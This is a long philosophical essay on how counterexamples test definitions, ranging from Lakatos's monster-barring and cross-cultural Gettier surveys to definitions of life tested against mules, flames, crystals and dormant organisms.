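It can be hard to say when an added clause is a real improvement and when it is an evasion. The philosopher Imre Lakatos discussed this problem in *Proofs and Refutations*, which follows the history of a mathematical theorem in the form of a classroom dialogue. The theorem, due to Euler, says that if a polyhedron has V vertices, E edges and F faces, then

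V − E + F = 2.

A cube, for instance, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

One pupil offers as a counterexample a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, protests that it is a monster, not a polyhedron. He says a polyhedron is a surface made of polygons, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Then someone joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which gives 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, and Delta has to add that exactly two faces meet at each edge. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and he needs another definition. Eventually a pupil suggests defining a polyhedron as something for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem true by definition and leave nothing to investigate.

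Lakatos called Delta's method monster-barring. Delta excludes cases by decree but presents each new definition as what everybody meant all along. Other pupils claim the theorem only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This restriction is honest and makes the theorem true, but it leaves out many dented solids that satisfy the formula and doesn't explain why other solids don't.

Lakatos preferred to look at the proof and find the step that fails for the counterexample. The dialogue uses Cauchy's proof, which begins by removing one face of the polyhedron and stretching the rest flat, as if it were rubber. This can't be done with the hollow cube, because removing a face from the outer surface leaves the inner one closed. It can't be done with the joined tetrahedra or the picture frame either. So we can exclude all three with a single condition, by restricting the theorem to polyhedra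 that can be flattened in this way.

That condition isn't enough. If a small cube sits in the middle of a larger cube's top face, the surface can still be flattened, but the formula gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The formula fails because the larger cube's top face is now a ring. In his proof, Cauchy goes on to draw lines across the faces, assuming that each line cuts a face in two, but a line from the inner edge of a ring to its outer edge doesn't. We therefore also need the condition that no face has a hole in it, and we can see why from the proof.

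A repair is ad hoc if the counterexample is the only reason for making it. A good repair has independent support and usually gives the right answer in cases that nobody had in mind when proposing it. By this standard, adding "except for sterile hybrids" to a definition of life that requires reproduction is monster-barring, because it accounts for the mule but would need another exception for sterile animals that aren't hybrids.

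Definitions of life don't have proofs, so Lakatos's method doesn't apply to them directly. The closest substitute would be a theory of why living things have the listed features, which would give us a reason to expect certain exceptions.

### When a theory can outweigh a verdict

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, argues that accepting the odd result can be reasonable, even if it sounds stubborn. He points out that philosophers treat counterexamples inconsistently. Utilitarianism implies that it would sometimes be right to punish an innocent person, which most people find very implausible, but few philosophers think this immediately refutes it. In the theory of knowledge, they usually treat a single implausible result as fatal to a theory.

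Weatherson proposes to judge a philosophical theory by four tests:

1. It should agree with most of our intuitions about cases, especially the strong ones.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
3. It should pick out a theoretically significant category, and do so in terms that are themselves significant.
4. It should be simple.

Weatherson uses "intuition" to mean how a case seems to us, which may differ from what we believe about it. Under the first test, a counterexample counts against a theory, but it counts less if the case is obscure or fantastic, or if we can explain why it misleads us. The justified-true-belief theory gets Gettier's cases wrong, but Weatherson thinks it does better than its rivals on the other three tests. He considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that this is enough to make the theory correct.

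Weatherson uses the example of whales to answer the obvious objection that saying Smith knows changes the meaning of "knows". People once called whales fish because they thought living in water was the most important thing fish had in common. They were wrong, and they could have found this out by learning more about other fish, without learning anything new about whales. He argues, following the philosopher David Lewis, that a word means the property that best combines fitting most of our use of the word with being reasonably "natural", meaning simple and theoretically important. Few properties are natural, so the best candidate may fail to match our usage in quite a large class of cases.

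Even if this theory of meaning is right, the argument requires justified true belief to be a natural category, and Gettier's cases give some reason to doubt that it is. Weatherson credits this objection to the philosopher Peter Klein and finds it compelling at first sight. There seem to be two ways of having a justified true belief. In one, the belief is justified in some sense because it is true, and in the other, it is a coincidence that the belief is both justified and true. If these two ways have little to do with each other, the category is a mixture, like a class made up of whales and fish.

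Smith's later behaviour supports Klein. If Smith learns that he has got the job himself, he will lose his reason for believing that the successful man has ten coins, even though what he has learned is true. Someone who had counted the successful man's coins, and so knew how many he had, could learn who he was without giving up her belief. The distinction between knowledge and lucky justified true belief therefore helps us predict which beliefs will survive new information, which is the sort of thing we expect of a natural category.

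Weatherson's other examples of mistaken intuitions also come with explanations. Gilbert Ryle thought that scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained that we rarely call an action voluntary unless something seems wrong with it, so the description sounds odd even when it is true. Weatherson offers no comparable explanation of why Smith seems not to know. It is also unclear how much weight simplicity should get. "True belief" is simpler than "justified true belief", but we reject it because it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If our verdict on lucky guesses is reason enough to reject the simpler theory, we need some explanation of why our verdict on Smith isn't reason enough to reject "justified true belief".

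Weatherson shows that a counterexample can be overruled, but knowledge is probably not a good example of this. His argument helps someone defending an unexpected verdict on computer viruses more than someone who denies that mules are alive. Mules resemble horses and donkeys in almost everything biologists study, so a category that included horses and donkeys but excluded mules would be less natural.

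Following the philosopher William Ramsey, Weatherson also argues that if a concept is based on a cluster of features, none of them essential, it should be easy to find members that fail at least one of a definition's conditions and hard to find nonmembers that meet them all. Wittgenstein's counterexamples to definitions of "game" fit this pattern, since they are all games that the definitions leave out. The counterexamples to definitions of knowledge are nearly all cases that the definitions wrongly include, which suggests that knowledge is not a cluster concept. Definitions of life have produced many errors of both kinds, such as including fire and excluding mules, so this test doesn't settle much about life.

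### Do people agree about the cases?

All of this assumes that people agree about Gettier's cases. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, were among the first to check. They suspected that philosophers might be training students to have the expected intuitions, or discouraging students who didn't, and that ordinary people from different cultures might disagree.

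In one study, undergraduates at Rutgers University read a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Most of the Western students gave the philosophers' answer, that Bob only believes it, but most of the East Asian students, and most of those with family origins in the Indian subcontinent, said that he really knows.

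Each of these last two groups contained only 23 students, so the margin of error is about twenty percentage points either way. In *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, Kim and Yuan repeated the survey at Yale University with exactly the same story and a larger sample, and the difference disappeared.

| Survey | Group | Students | "Only believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | Western | 66 | 74% |
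| Weinberg and colleagues | East Asian | 23 | 43% |
| Weinberg and colleagues | Indian subcontinent | 23 | 39% |
| Kim and Yuan | Caucasian | 58 | 86% |
| Kim and Yuan | East Asian | 82 | 85% |

Among the East Asian students at Yale, 84% of those whose first language was not English said that Bob only believes it, compared with 87% of those whose first language was English. This makes it less likely that the students answered as they did because they had grown up in the United States. Kim and Yuan also describe two earlier attempts to reproduce the difference, by Jennifer Nagel and colleagues in Canada and by Hamid Seyedsayamdost, mainly in Britain. Neither found the difference, although Nagel's team offered different answer options and Seyedsayamdost altered the story in one of his samples.

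These surveys were all in English. Machery and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one of their Gettier cases, Paul Jones is worried because his wife Mary hasn't come home. He rings a hospital and hears that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is a different woman, but his wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. The participants also read a second Gettier case, along with one clear case of knowledge and one of false belief.

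The team surveyed 521 people and removed those who failed basic checks, which left 409. It then removed those who thought that any of the characters' beliefs were unjustified. This makes sense, because someone who thinks that Paul's belief is unjustified doesn't regard the story as a case of justified true belief. But it removed 164 people, 40% of those remaining, so many readers evidently didn't accept that every story met the conditions. The final sample had 64 Americans, 37 Brazilians, 40 Indians and 104 Japanese, most of them students. The results were much the same when the team put the 164 people back.

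The answers depended on how the team asked. When asked simply whether the character knows, most American, Brazilian and Japanese participants said no in both Gettier cases, but only about a third of the Indian participants, who answered in Bengali, said no. The team also asked participants to choose between two answers, that the character knows or that he feels as if he knows but doesn't actually know. On this question the four countries didn't differ significantly, and between 65% and 95% of each group chose the second answer.

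Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali word for "know" can also cover mere belief, and that the longer question brought out the stricter meaning. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The longer question also described the mistake, which might have prompted people to deny knowledge. It can't have had the same effect in every case, because far fewer people denied knowledge in the clear case. The team concludes that people in all four cultures have a concept that requires more than justified true belief, though not necessarily the same concept.

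A much larger study supports the effect but found that its size depended on the story. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered replication report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in Gettier cases. The difference was smallest for the story about a counterfeit object, which came from an earlier study that had found no effect. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, report that people are less willing to attribute knowledge when the character's evidence is only apparent than when it is authentic, but that some of their results differed between the United States and India.

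People agree more about some of the simpler cases. Weinberg and colleagues also asked about Dave, who sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and is right about half the time. One time he has the feeling and the coin does land heads. Only 2 of 61 Western students said that Dave really knew, and none of the 8 East Asian students did. This agreement that a lucky guess isn't knowledge makes Dave's case a safer basis than Bob's for rejecting a definition. A critic who has to rely on a case like Bob's would do well to build several similar ones, since the verdict may depend on some detail of the story.

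## Testing definitions of life by energy use, metabolism and self-maintenance

Nearly everyone agrees that a mule is alive and a candle flame is not, whichever definition of life they prefer, so these two make good test cases. Definitions based on what organisms do with matter and energy usually count the mule as alive, since mules eat, breathe and heal as well as horses do, but they exclude the flame much less reliably.

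### Koshland's seven pillars

Koshland recalled a conference at which eminent scientists spent hours looking for a definition of life and finally settled on the ability to reproduce. Somebody then pointed out that a single rabbit would be dead by this standard, while a male and a female together would be alive. Koshland himself preferred a list of seven principles, which he called pillars:

1. Program: an organised plan of the system's ingredients and of how they interact over time. On Earth, DNA carries it.
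2. Improvisation: a way of changing the program, which on Earth is mutation and selection.
3. Compartmentalization: a surface that confines the system to a limited volume.
4. Energy: a continuing supply from outside.
5. Regeneration: replacing what wears out, or starting afresh with a new generation.
6. Adaptability: quick responses that leave the program unchanged, such as pulling a hand out of a fire.
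7. Seclusion: keeping chemical pathways from interfering with one another, which enzymes do by acting only on particular molecules.

Koshland gives physical reasons for the features on his list, whereas textbook writers mostly compile theirs by observing what organisms do, such as grow, respond and reproduce. An organism needs a compartment because the speed of a reaction depends on how concentrated the chemicals are, so diluting the contents of a cell kills it even though every molecule in it still works. It also needs regeneration because its parts wear out. A heart that beats sixty times a minute beats about 2.2 billion times in seventy years (Koshland's own figure of 92 million leaves out the 24 hours in a day), and it lasts only because the body keeps replacing its proteins.

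These reasons help us judge the computer virus, the most awkward false inclusion. Koh and Ling go through the list item by item, adapting an earlier argument by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford. A virus's code has a definite beginning and end, which they count as its boundary. It uses electricity and processor time, some viruses rewrite their own code, and separate procedures keep its operations apart. But Koshland wanted a boundary because dissolved chemicals drift away from one another, and the instructions in a file don't. The file has a boundary in some sense, but it doesn't serve Koshland's purpose. Koh and Ling could reply that he allowed other mechanisms to implement his principles, but he didn't specify how different they could be, so the list doesn't settle whether a computer virus qualifies.

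The mule is also a problem for Koshland's list. A mule meets the regeneration criterion, because Koshland treats having offspring as only one way of countering wear and notes that an organism with perfect self-repair wouldn't need offspring. But it doesn't meet the improvisation criterion, because no single animal evolves. We could count a rabbit as improvising because it belongs to a population that evolves, but mules don't form a breeding population.

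Cleland and Chyba compare Koshland's list to defining water as wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching. The comparison is a little unfair to compartments and seclusion, which Koshland derives from chemistry. The more general worry is that we know of only one example of life. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, discusses an eight-item list by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin, which includes metabolism, self-reproduction and stability under perturbations. He objects that observing life on Earth cannot show which of these features are essential to life and which merely happen to be common here. Koshland's argument about dilution applies to any organism that runs on dissolved chemicals, on Earth or elsewhere, but he has no comparable argument that life must run on them.

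### Schrödinger's thermodynamic account

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger looked for a single principle in his 1944 book *What is Life?*. He called a piece of matter alive when it goes on "doing something", such as moving or exchanging material with its surroundings, for much longer than we would expect of inanimate matter in similar circumstances. Most things run down quickly if we leave them alone. Friction stops their motion, their temperature evens out, and any chemicals in them that tend to react do so. They end up in thermodynamic equilibrium, a state in which nothing observable happens.

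Equilibrium is the state of maximum entropy. When a body slowly takes in an amount of heat q at absolute temperature T, its entropy rises by q/T. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules at 273 kelvin, so the entropy of the water rises by 334/273 ≈ 1.22 joules per kelvin. Boltzmann's formula connects this quantity with disorder:

S = k log D,

where S is the entropy, k is a constant and D measures the disorder of the atoms. Melting destroys the regular arrangement of the ice crystal, so D increases.

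Everything that goes on inside an organism produces entropy. If σ is the rate at which it produces entropy, and Φ is the rate at which it gets rid of entropy to its surroundings (less whatever it takes in), then

dS/dt = σ − Φ.

An adult animal keeps its entropy S roughly constant by exporting entropy (Φ) as fast as it produces it (σ). It eats well-ordered food and gives off waste and heat. Schrödinger described organisms as feeding on "negative entropy". A resting person who loses 100 watts of heat through skin at about 306 kelvin exports roughly 100/306 ≈ 0.33 joules per kelvin of entropy each second.

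This explains why an adult who has stopped growing still has to eat. Schrödinger pointed out that nobody could gain anything by swapping one nitrogen atom, or one calorie, for another just like it. But his colleague Francis Simon objected that the argument doesn't explain why we can't live on charcoal or diamond pulp. Charcoal, together with the oxygen needed to burn it, is also very well ordered in the physicist's sense. Schrödinger conceded that the energy content of food matters too, because we must replace the heat we give off. He added that for physicists he would have written about free energy, G = H − TS, where H is (roughly) the energy content. At constant temperature and pressure, a process can run by itself only if it lowers G. But burning charcoal lowers G a great deal, so free energy doesn't explain why we can't eat it either. We can't because we have no enzymes that can break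 it down.

The definition also compares living matter with what we would expect of "inanimate" matter, so we must already be able to tell the two apart. Schrödinger himself describes a sealed case containing a glass of pure water and a glass of sugared water. Over several days, the pure water slowly evaporates and condenses into the sugared water. He dismisses the example because nobody would mistake it for life. Cleland and Chyba argue that anyone who calls an exception unimportant is relying on criteria that the definition doesn't contain.

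### Why flames and crystals pass some of the tests

A candle flame stays far from equilibrium for hours by taking in fuel and giving off heat and waste, as Schrödinger's account requires. Its heat melts the wax, which rises through the wick and evaporates. The vapour reacts with oxygen and releases more heat, which melts more wax. Hot gas rises and fresh air flows in underneath, so the flame keeps its pointed shape as long as fuel and oxygen arrive at a steady rate. It spreads by heating nearby fuel until it ignites. Rennard classes flames and vortices with organisms as dissipative structures, the chemist Ilya Prigogine's term for ordered structures that persist by using up energy.

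A crystal grows differently. When a solution contains more salt than it can hold, ions keep landing on the crystal's surface and leaving again. Several oppositely charged neighbours tightly hold an ion that fits into a corner of the lattice, while an ion in the wrong position soon comes off, so a regular pattern builds up without a plan.

The crystal doesn't break the law that total entropy cannot decrease, because it gives off heat as it forms. Ignoring small corrections for temperature, a gram of water freezing at −10 °C (263 kelvin) loses 1.22 joules per kelvin of entropy, but the 334 joules of heat it releases raise the entropy of the surroundings by 334/263 ≈ 1.27 joules per kelvin. The total rises by about 0.05, so the water can freeze. At 10 °C (283 kelvin), the surroundings would gain only 334/283 ≈ 1.18, less than the water would lose, so it stays liquid.

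Cleland and Chyba think thermodynamic definitions have difficulty excluding crystals. This is true of definitions that count anything that creates order as alive, but Schrödinger's handles crystals better, because a growing crystal is moving toward equilibrium and, once there, keeps its order without taking in anything more. The flame is a much stronger counterexample to his account. *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, makes the same distinction when it discusses growth, saying that crystals only add material on the outside, while new atoms pass through a fire.

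Definitions of life that require ongoing activity wrongly exclude frozen embryos. Clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, sometimes for decades, and during that time an embryo does nothing that Schrödinger would count as "doing something". It stays out of equilibrium only because reactions are extremely slow at that temperature. A lump of coal in air also stays out of equilibrium because it reacts very slowly with oxygen. A definition that counts anything out of equilibrium as alive would therefore include coal, while one that requires living things to stay out of equilibrium through continual exchange with their surroundings would exclude the embryo.

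### Metabolism

*The Definition of Life*, a set of University of Colorado lecture notes, gives a metabolic definition on which "a thing is alive if it consumes matter, excretes matter, and grows". The notes test this as both a necessary and a sufficient condition. The definition explains how an animal can replace most of its atoms and remain the same animal, and it correctly includes mules. But it also includes fire, which isn't alive, because a fire consumes wood and oxygen, excretes carbon dioxide and water vapour, and grows.

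Biologists normally mean more than this by metabolism. In a cell, enzymes guide food molecules through a long series of reactions, and the cell stores some of the energy they release and spends it on building its own parts. One way to exclude fire is therefore to require that a living system make its own catalysts, the substances that speed up its reactions. Unfortunately, some flames do something very similar. When hydrogen burns, single hydrogen atoms keep the reaction going, and several steps together have the result

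H + 3H₂ + O₂ → 3H + 2H₂O.

One hydrogen atom goes in and three come out, so the flame makes more of what drives it. A defender could argue that these atoms are short-lived intermediates and that only large, selective molecules like enzymes count as catalysts. This excludes the flame but ties the definition more closely to the chemistry of life on Earth. The definition would also exclude people if it required an organism to make everything its catalysts need, because several of our enzymes need thiamine (vitamin B1), which we have to get from food.

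Another repair is to require a membrane, which flames and crystals lack. But a chemist can enclose purified enzymes in a fatty bubble and supply them with sugar, and they will carry out the first few reactions by which a cell breaks sugar down. Few people would call the bubble alive, since the enzymes eventually fall apart and nothing replaces them. We could exclude it by also requiring the reactions to produce the enzymes and the membrane, which is close to the definition of life as autopoiesis.

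### Dormant organisms and the word "can"

None of these repairs helps with organisms that have stopped metabolizing. The Colorado notes mention seeds, spores, the eggs sold as "sea monkeys", and tardigrades (water bears), tiny animals that can survive losing nearly all their water. A dried tardigrade shows little or no measurable metabolism, but it walks again after a few drops of water. It would be odd to say that it had been dead, since we don't think water can bring dead animals back to life.

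The notes suggest requiring only the ability to metabolize. To test this proposal, we need to know what "can" means in it. Presumably,

x can metabolize if and only if, in some circumstances belonging to a class C, x would metabolize.

Which things pass now depends on what C contains. If C contains only the addition of water, the tardigrade passes and the frozen embryo fails, because the embryo also has to be warmed at the right speed and cleared of the chemicals that protected it from ice. If C contains anything a sufficiently skilled technician could do, a recently dead seed might also pass, because the technician could repair its membranes. If C has no limit, a jar of the right chemicals passes too.

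If C covered only what we can do now, whether an organism counted as alive would depend on our technology. Nobody could revive a frozen mammalian embryo before the 1970s, so an embryo frozen in 1960 would have been dead, while an exactly similar one today is alive. It seems better to exclude from C any outside help that rebuilds the organism. Spores repair some of their own DNA damage when they germinate, so we would have to allow repairs the organism makes itself. We would then need to say what makes a repair the organism's own work and not a technician's, which is close to asking what a self-maintaining system is.

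Defining living things as those that can metabolize also fails to explain what gives them that ability. Sugar can dissolve even while it is dry, and chemists explain this by the structure of its molecules. Likewise, a viable seed must have some structural feature now that a dead seed lacks. The metabolic definition was supposed to describe that difference, but "can metabolize" only implies that it exists.

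The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti instead divided everything into the living, the potentially living (such as resting seeds and dried or frozen microorganisms), the dead, and the non-living. Dormant organisms then don't refute a metabolic definition of the living, because Gánti agrees that they aren't currently living. This change of verdict is reasonable, since it still distinguishes a dormant seed from a dead one. But he defines death as an irreversible change, and whether a change is reversible depends on which methods of reversing it we allow, so we would still have to choose a class like C.

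### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed to define living things by how they are organised. They called this organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-producing". In the formulation that Rennard quotes, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components do two things:

The system's components interact and change in ways that continually regenerate the network that produced them, and they make the system a distinct unit in space by determining where the network extends.

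Maturana and Varela held that a system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic and exists in physical space. Varela later simplified the test to three criteria. The system must have a semipermeable boundary, produce that boundary from within, and enclose within it reactions that regenerate the system's components.

This definition handles most of the earlier cases well. It excludes a flame, which has no membrane, a crystal, which doesn't produce its ions, and the bubble of purified enzymes, which makes neither its enzymes nor its membrane. It includes mules, and would include a bacterium that maintained itself but never divided. *Autopoiesis* (Varela et al., 1974), the first English paper on the theory, illustrated the definition with a computer simulation of a minimal case. The simulation doesn't count as alive, because the definition requires autopoiesis in physical space.

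Rennard offers Bénard cells, the regular convection currents that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below, as a counterexample. He considers them autopoietic but plainly inert. However, they fail all three of Varela's criteria. The currents keep their pattern, but they only circulate the liquid and don't produce any of its molecules. They also have no membrane, since a Bénard cell's edge is just where neighbouring currents meet.

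A better counterexample comes from the theory's own supporters, who describe a minimal autopoietic system whose boundary consists of a single substance, S. A nutrient passes through the boundary and turns into S inside, while existing S breaks down into waste. The system maintains itself if S forms as fast as it breaks down, and it grows and may divide if S forms faster. In the 1990s chemists in Zürich made systems along these lines, including hollow bubbles of fatty acid that grew and multiplied as an oily compound turned into more fatty acid in their membranes. These bubbles meet the criteria or come very close, but hardly anyone would call them alive.

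Even the ideal version maintains itself only precariously. Suppose the system is a sphere of radius r that makes S at a rate g per unit of volume and loses it at a rate h per unit of area. Its net gain is

(4/3)πr³g − 4πr²h = 4πr²(gr/3 − h),

which is zero only when r = 3h/g. A slightly larger sphere keeps growing, and a slightly smaller one shrinks until it disappears. Real cells adjust the rates of their reactions, but none of the three criteria requires a system to do so. Koshland's list has an advantage here, because it includes adaptability.

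Human red blood cells are the clearest false exclusion. A mature red blood cell burns sugar for about four months, but it has lost the machinery for making proteins and can't replace its parts. A defender of the definition could call the cell a non-living part of a living thing, though most biologists would find that odd. Dormant spores are also excluded because they are not regenerating anything, and including them because they can do so leads back to the class C.

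### Parasites and self-sufficiency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to calling life self-sustaining because parasites do not sustain themselves. A tapeworm, for example, has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. Microsporidia, single-celled parasites related to fungi, take energy-carrying molecules from the cells they live in.

If "self-sustaining" means not depending on other organisms, the condition excludes all animals as well as parasites, because animals eat other organisms or their products. Plants can make all twenty standard amino acids used in proteins, but humans must get nine of them from food. So humans don't produce all their components either, unless proteins count as components and amino acids count as food. A parasite that imports some of its membrane molecules differs from humans in how much it gets ready-made.

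On a weaker reading, something is self-sustaining if it keeps itself going in a suitable environment. Parasites then qualify, with the host as their environment, but so does a flame with a supply of wax and air. Maturana and Varela's definition of life as autopoiesis excludes the flame because it also requires the system to produce its own boundary. It excludes viruses too, because the host cell makes their parts. The definition is therefore fairly clear about whether most parasites are alive, but it doesn't specify how much a system may import before it stops counting as self-producing.

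### The chemoton

Gánti developed his model of a minimal living thing, the chemoton, at about the same time as Maturana and Varela. According to National Geographic, he found that metabolism and genes would drift apart if left to themselves, so he added a membrane, which also had to be able to make more of itself. A simplified version of the chemistry, with X for nutrients and Y for waste, is

A + X → 2A + V + T′ + Y
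P + nV → 2P + nR
T′ + R → T.

In the top line, a metabolic cycle doubles its starting material A and also makes V, a building block for genes, and T′, an unfinished membrane molecule. In the middle line, copying a template P, a chain of n building blocks, releases a by-product R. In the bottom line, R turns T′ into a finished membrane molecule T. The membrane can therefore grow only as fast as copies of the template appear, even though the template needn't contain any instructions.

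This arrangement also explains why a chemoton divides. Suppose its contents and its membrane have both doubled. A sphere with twice the surface area has 2√2 ≈ 2.83 times the volume, but the contents fill only twice the volume. The membrane becomes slack, and its area is exactly enough to enclose the contents in two spheres of the original size.

The chemoton wrongly counts fewer nonliving things as alive than autopoiesis does. It excludes the Zürich bubbles, which have no template, as well as flames and crystals. But Cleland and Chyba mention a hypothesis that early organisms consisted of proteins and metabolized before anything could copy genes exactly. The chemoton excludes such organisms by definition, while autopoiesis could include them. Rennard reports a proposal to add a self-description to autopoiesis, which would have a similar effect, and he calls it useful but ad hoc. Gánti's template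 is less ad hoc because it has a function in the model, but he hasn't shown that only a template could perform that function.

Both proposals do better than lists because they specify how the parts are related. A car has a boundary, an energy supply and separate systems that don't interfere with one another, and it may have a program, but its engine doesn't build its bodywork. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, place autopoiesis in a wider tradition of theories that describe living systems mainly by their organisation. Rennard objects that such an organisation is either complete or not, whereas life presumably arose gradually. But a gradual process can complete an organisation at a definite point, since a network of reactions may gain its members one at a time and become self-producing only when the last one appears.

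Both definitions are harder to apply to anything larger than a cell. Varela long resisted extending autopoiesis beyond single cells, and only in 1996 did he publicly accept that its criteria could apply to mammals and trees. When a mule dies, many of its cells go on metabolizing and repairing their membranes for hours. Each of these cells still meets the definition, so the mule must have lost some organisation that its cells had as a group. Maturana and Varela's definition would have to specify which of the mule's reactions belong to that organisation before we could use it to determine when the mule died.

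## Testing definitions of life by reproduction and evolution

A candle flame is hard to exclude from definitions of life based on energy use, but definitions based on evolution exclude it easily. One flame can light another, so in a sense flames reproduce, but they pass nothing on. A candle burns the same way whether we light it from a match or a gas ring, because its flame depends on the wax and the air, not on the flame that lit it. Natural selection requires differences that offspring inherit, and flames have none. Mules are a problem for definitions that require reproduction, because they are alive and inherit traits from their parents but have no offspring.

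### Joyce's formulation

Under the Darwinian definition, life is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Cleland and Chyba trace the definition to two pieces that Joyce published in 1994, one of them the foreword to a collection on the origin of life. Joyce wrote "self-sustained" and "capable of undergoing", which seems to mean the same thing. Benner credits a panel of scientists that NASA convened that year. The definition became popular with researchers on the origin of life. It implies that life began when Darwinian evolution began, which gives them a fairly definite event to explain.

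According to Benner, the panel members explained that by "self-sustaining" they meant only that life must not depend on an intelligent being, such as a gardener or keeper, for its sustenance. Life can still need outside supplies, as animals need food. This also answers the objection in *Origins of Genetic Coding* that living organisation isn't self-sustaining because it needs an outside source of free energy, since a source such as the sun isn't an intelligent being.

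The domestic silk moth, however, is clearly alive but depends on keepers. After thousands of years of breeding, the adults can't fly and the caterpillars rely on people to bring them leaves. The panel could reply that it was defining life as a whole, which existed without keepers for billions of years. But then almost anything that occurs in nature counts as self-sustaining, including viruses. On a stricter reading, a self-sustaining system must have its own machinery for keeping itself going, which viruses lack. Most disputes about borderline cases depend on which reading we choose.

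The word "chemical" excludes computer programs and the beings of pure energy in science fiction. It doesn't specify any particular chemistry, which *Biological Catalysis and Information Storage Have Relied on N-Glycosyl Derivatives of β-D-Ribofuranose* counts as an advantage, because the first organisms may have used different molecules from ours. Benner admits that we would change the definition at once if we met a talking energy being, but says we don't do so now because we don't believe such beings could exist. On his account, the definition reflects what its authors think is possible, so an imaginary case can't refute it unless there is some reason to think the case could occur.

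"System" is hard to combine with "capable of Darwinian evolution". Ma (2016), in *The essence of life*, points out that no individual evolves, so the system must be a population or a lineage. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* takes "capable of" to refer to the future, and mentions a suggestion that life also needs an evolutionary past. That requirement would mean nobody could build an organism from scratch, because it would have no ancestors. But if a laboratory assembled an exact copy of a bacterium, molecule by molecule, and it grew and divided, it would be very strange to deny that it was alive.

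The definition also doesn't specify how good the inheritance has to be. Suppose that some cells contain a useful protein, and that chemistry alone would give each cell a certain default amount of it. Let xₙ be the average excess over that amount in generation n. In each generation, the cells with less of the protein tend to die, which raises the average among the survivors by s, and the offspring inherit a fraction b of the survivors' excess. Then

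xₙ₊₁ = b(xₙ + s).

If b is 0, the offspring return to the default, and nothing evolves however many cells die. If b is 1, the excess grows by s every generation without limit. If b is ½, the excess rises towards s and levels off there, because the offspring then lose as much as selection adds. A population whose members copy themselves badly can therefore evolve a little and then stop. It is unclear whether such a population is "capable of Darwinian evolution" in the intended sense.

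### Living things that don't evolve

A definition of life that requires every organism to be able to reproduce would wrongly exclude most mules. A mule gets 32 chromosomes from its mother, a horse, and 31 from its father, a donkey. The two sets don't pair up properly when eggs or sperm form, so mules are almost always sterile. A few female mules have had foals, and the definition would count only fertile mules like these as alive.

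Sterile workers are a much more numerous exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several species of social insect are rigidly divided into castes that reproduce and castes that don't, and that many of those that don't reproduce care for the young. Natural selection can still shape sterile workers. If the workers in one colony defend the nest unusually well, their queen will have more surviving offspring, some of which carry the same genes. A mule's strength doesn't help its relatives leave more offspring in this way.

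Suppose the last two members of a tortoise species are a male and a fertile female on different islands. When the male dies, the population can no longer evolve. If being alive required belonging to a population that can evolve, the female would stop being alive at that moment, although nothing had happened to her.

The hypothetical protein-based cells that the chemoton excludes would be another exception. These cells, which Cleland and Chyba take from the physicist Freeman Dyson, would have divided without copying any molecule exactly, so Darwinian evolution would not yet have begun. Cleland and Chyba say that Dyson's theory of life's origin is not currently favoured, but they think we would be unlikely to call organisms lifeless just because they evolved in some non-Darwinian way.

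In terms of the model above, Dyson's cells are a clear counterexample only if b is zero or close to it. The daughter cells would need enough of the right proteins to keep metabolizing, so they would have to resemble their parents somewhat. If they also inherited some of the differences among the parent cells, selection could act on those differences and the cells would evolve, though perhaps not very far. The mule is a better counterexample because we know that mules exist and are alive.

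### Is the population reply ad hoc?

Defenders of the definition usually reply that evolution is a property of populations, and that an individual is alive because of its connection with one. In *What Does “the RNA World” Mean to “the Origin of Life”?*, Ma splits the definition in two, defining a life form as any form of matter that can undergo Darwinian evolution and a living entity as an individual, self-sustaining chemical system. In nature, such individuals are products of evolution and may contribute to further evolution. Cleland and Chyba had already criticised a similar division between "life" and "living entities", arguing that its defenders need to show that it is more than an ad hoc attempt to protect a particular definition.

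This charge seems too harsh. A fertile rabbit doesn't evolve any more than a mule does, so we would have to distinguish the individual from the lineage even if there were no mules. The distinction therefore has independent support, unlike an exception for sterile hybrids.

The connection between the individual and the population is much harder to define. If an individual is alive because it belongs to a population that can evolve, then rabbits count as alive, but mules don't, because they don't form a breeding population, and neither does the last tortoise of its species. If an individual is alive because an evolving population produced it, then mules, worker insects and the tortoise all count as alive, but so do corpses and shed antlers, while a bacterium built from scratch in a laboratory doesn't.

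Ma can exclude the corpse because he requires a living entity to be self-sustaining. But his remark about evolution seems to describe how living entities arise in nature, and not to be a further condition. If so, an individual is alive whenever it is a self-sustaining chemical system, and flames are alive again unless we read "self-sustaining" strictly. We could make evolution a real condition as follows:

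An individual is alive if and only if it sustains itself and either comes from a population that could evolve or could found one.

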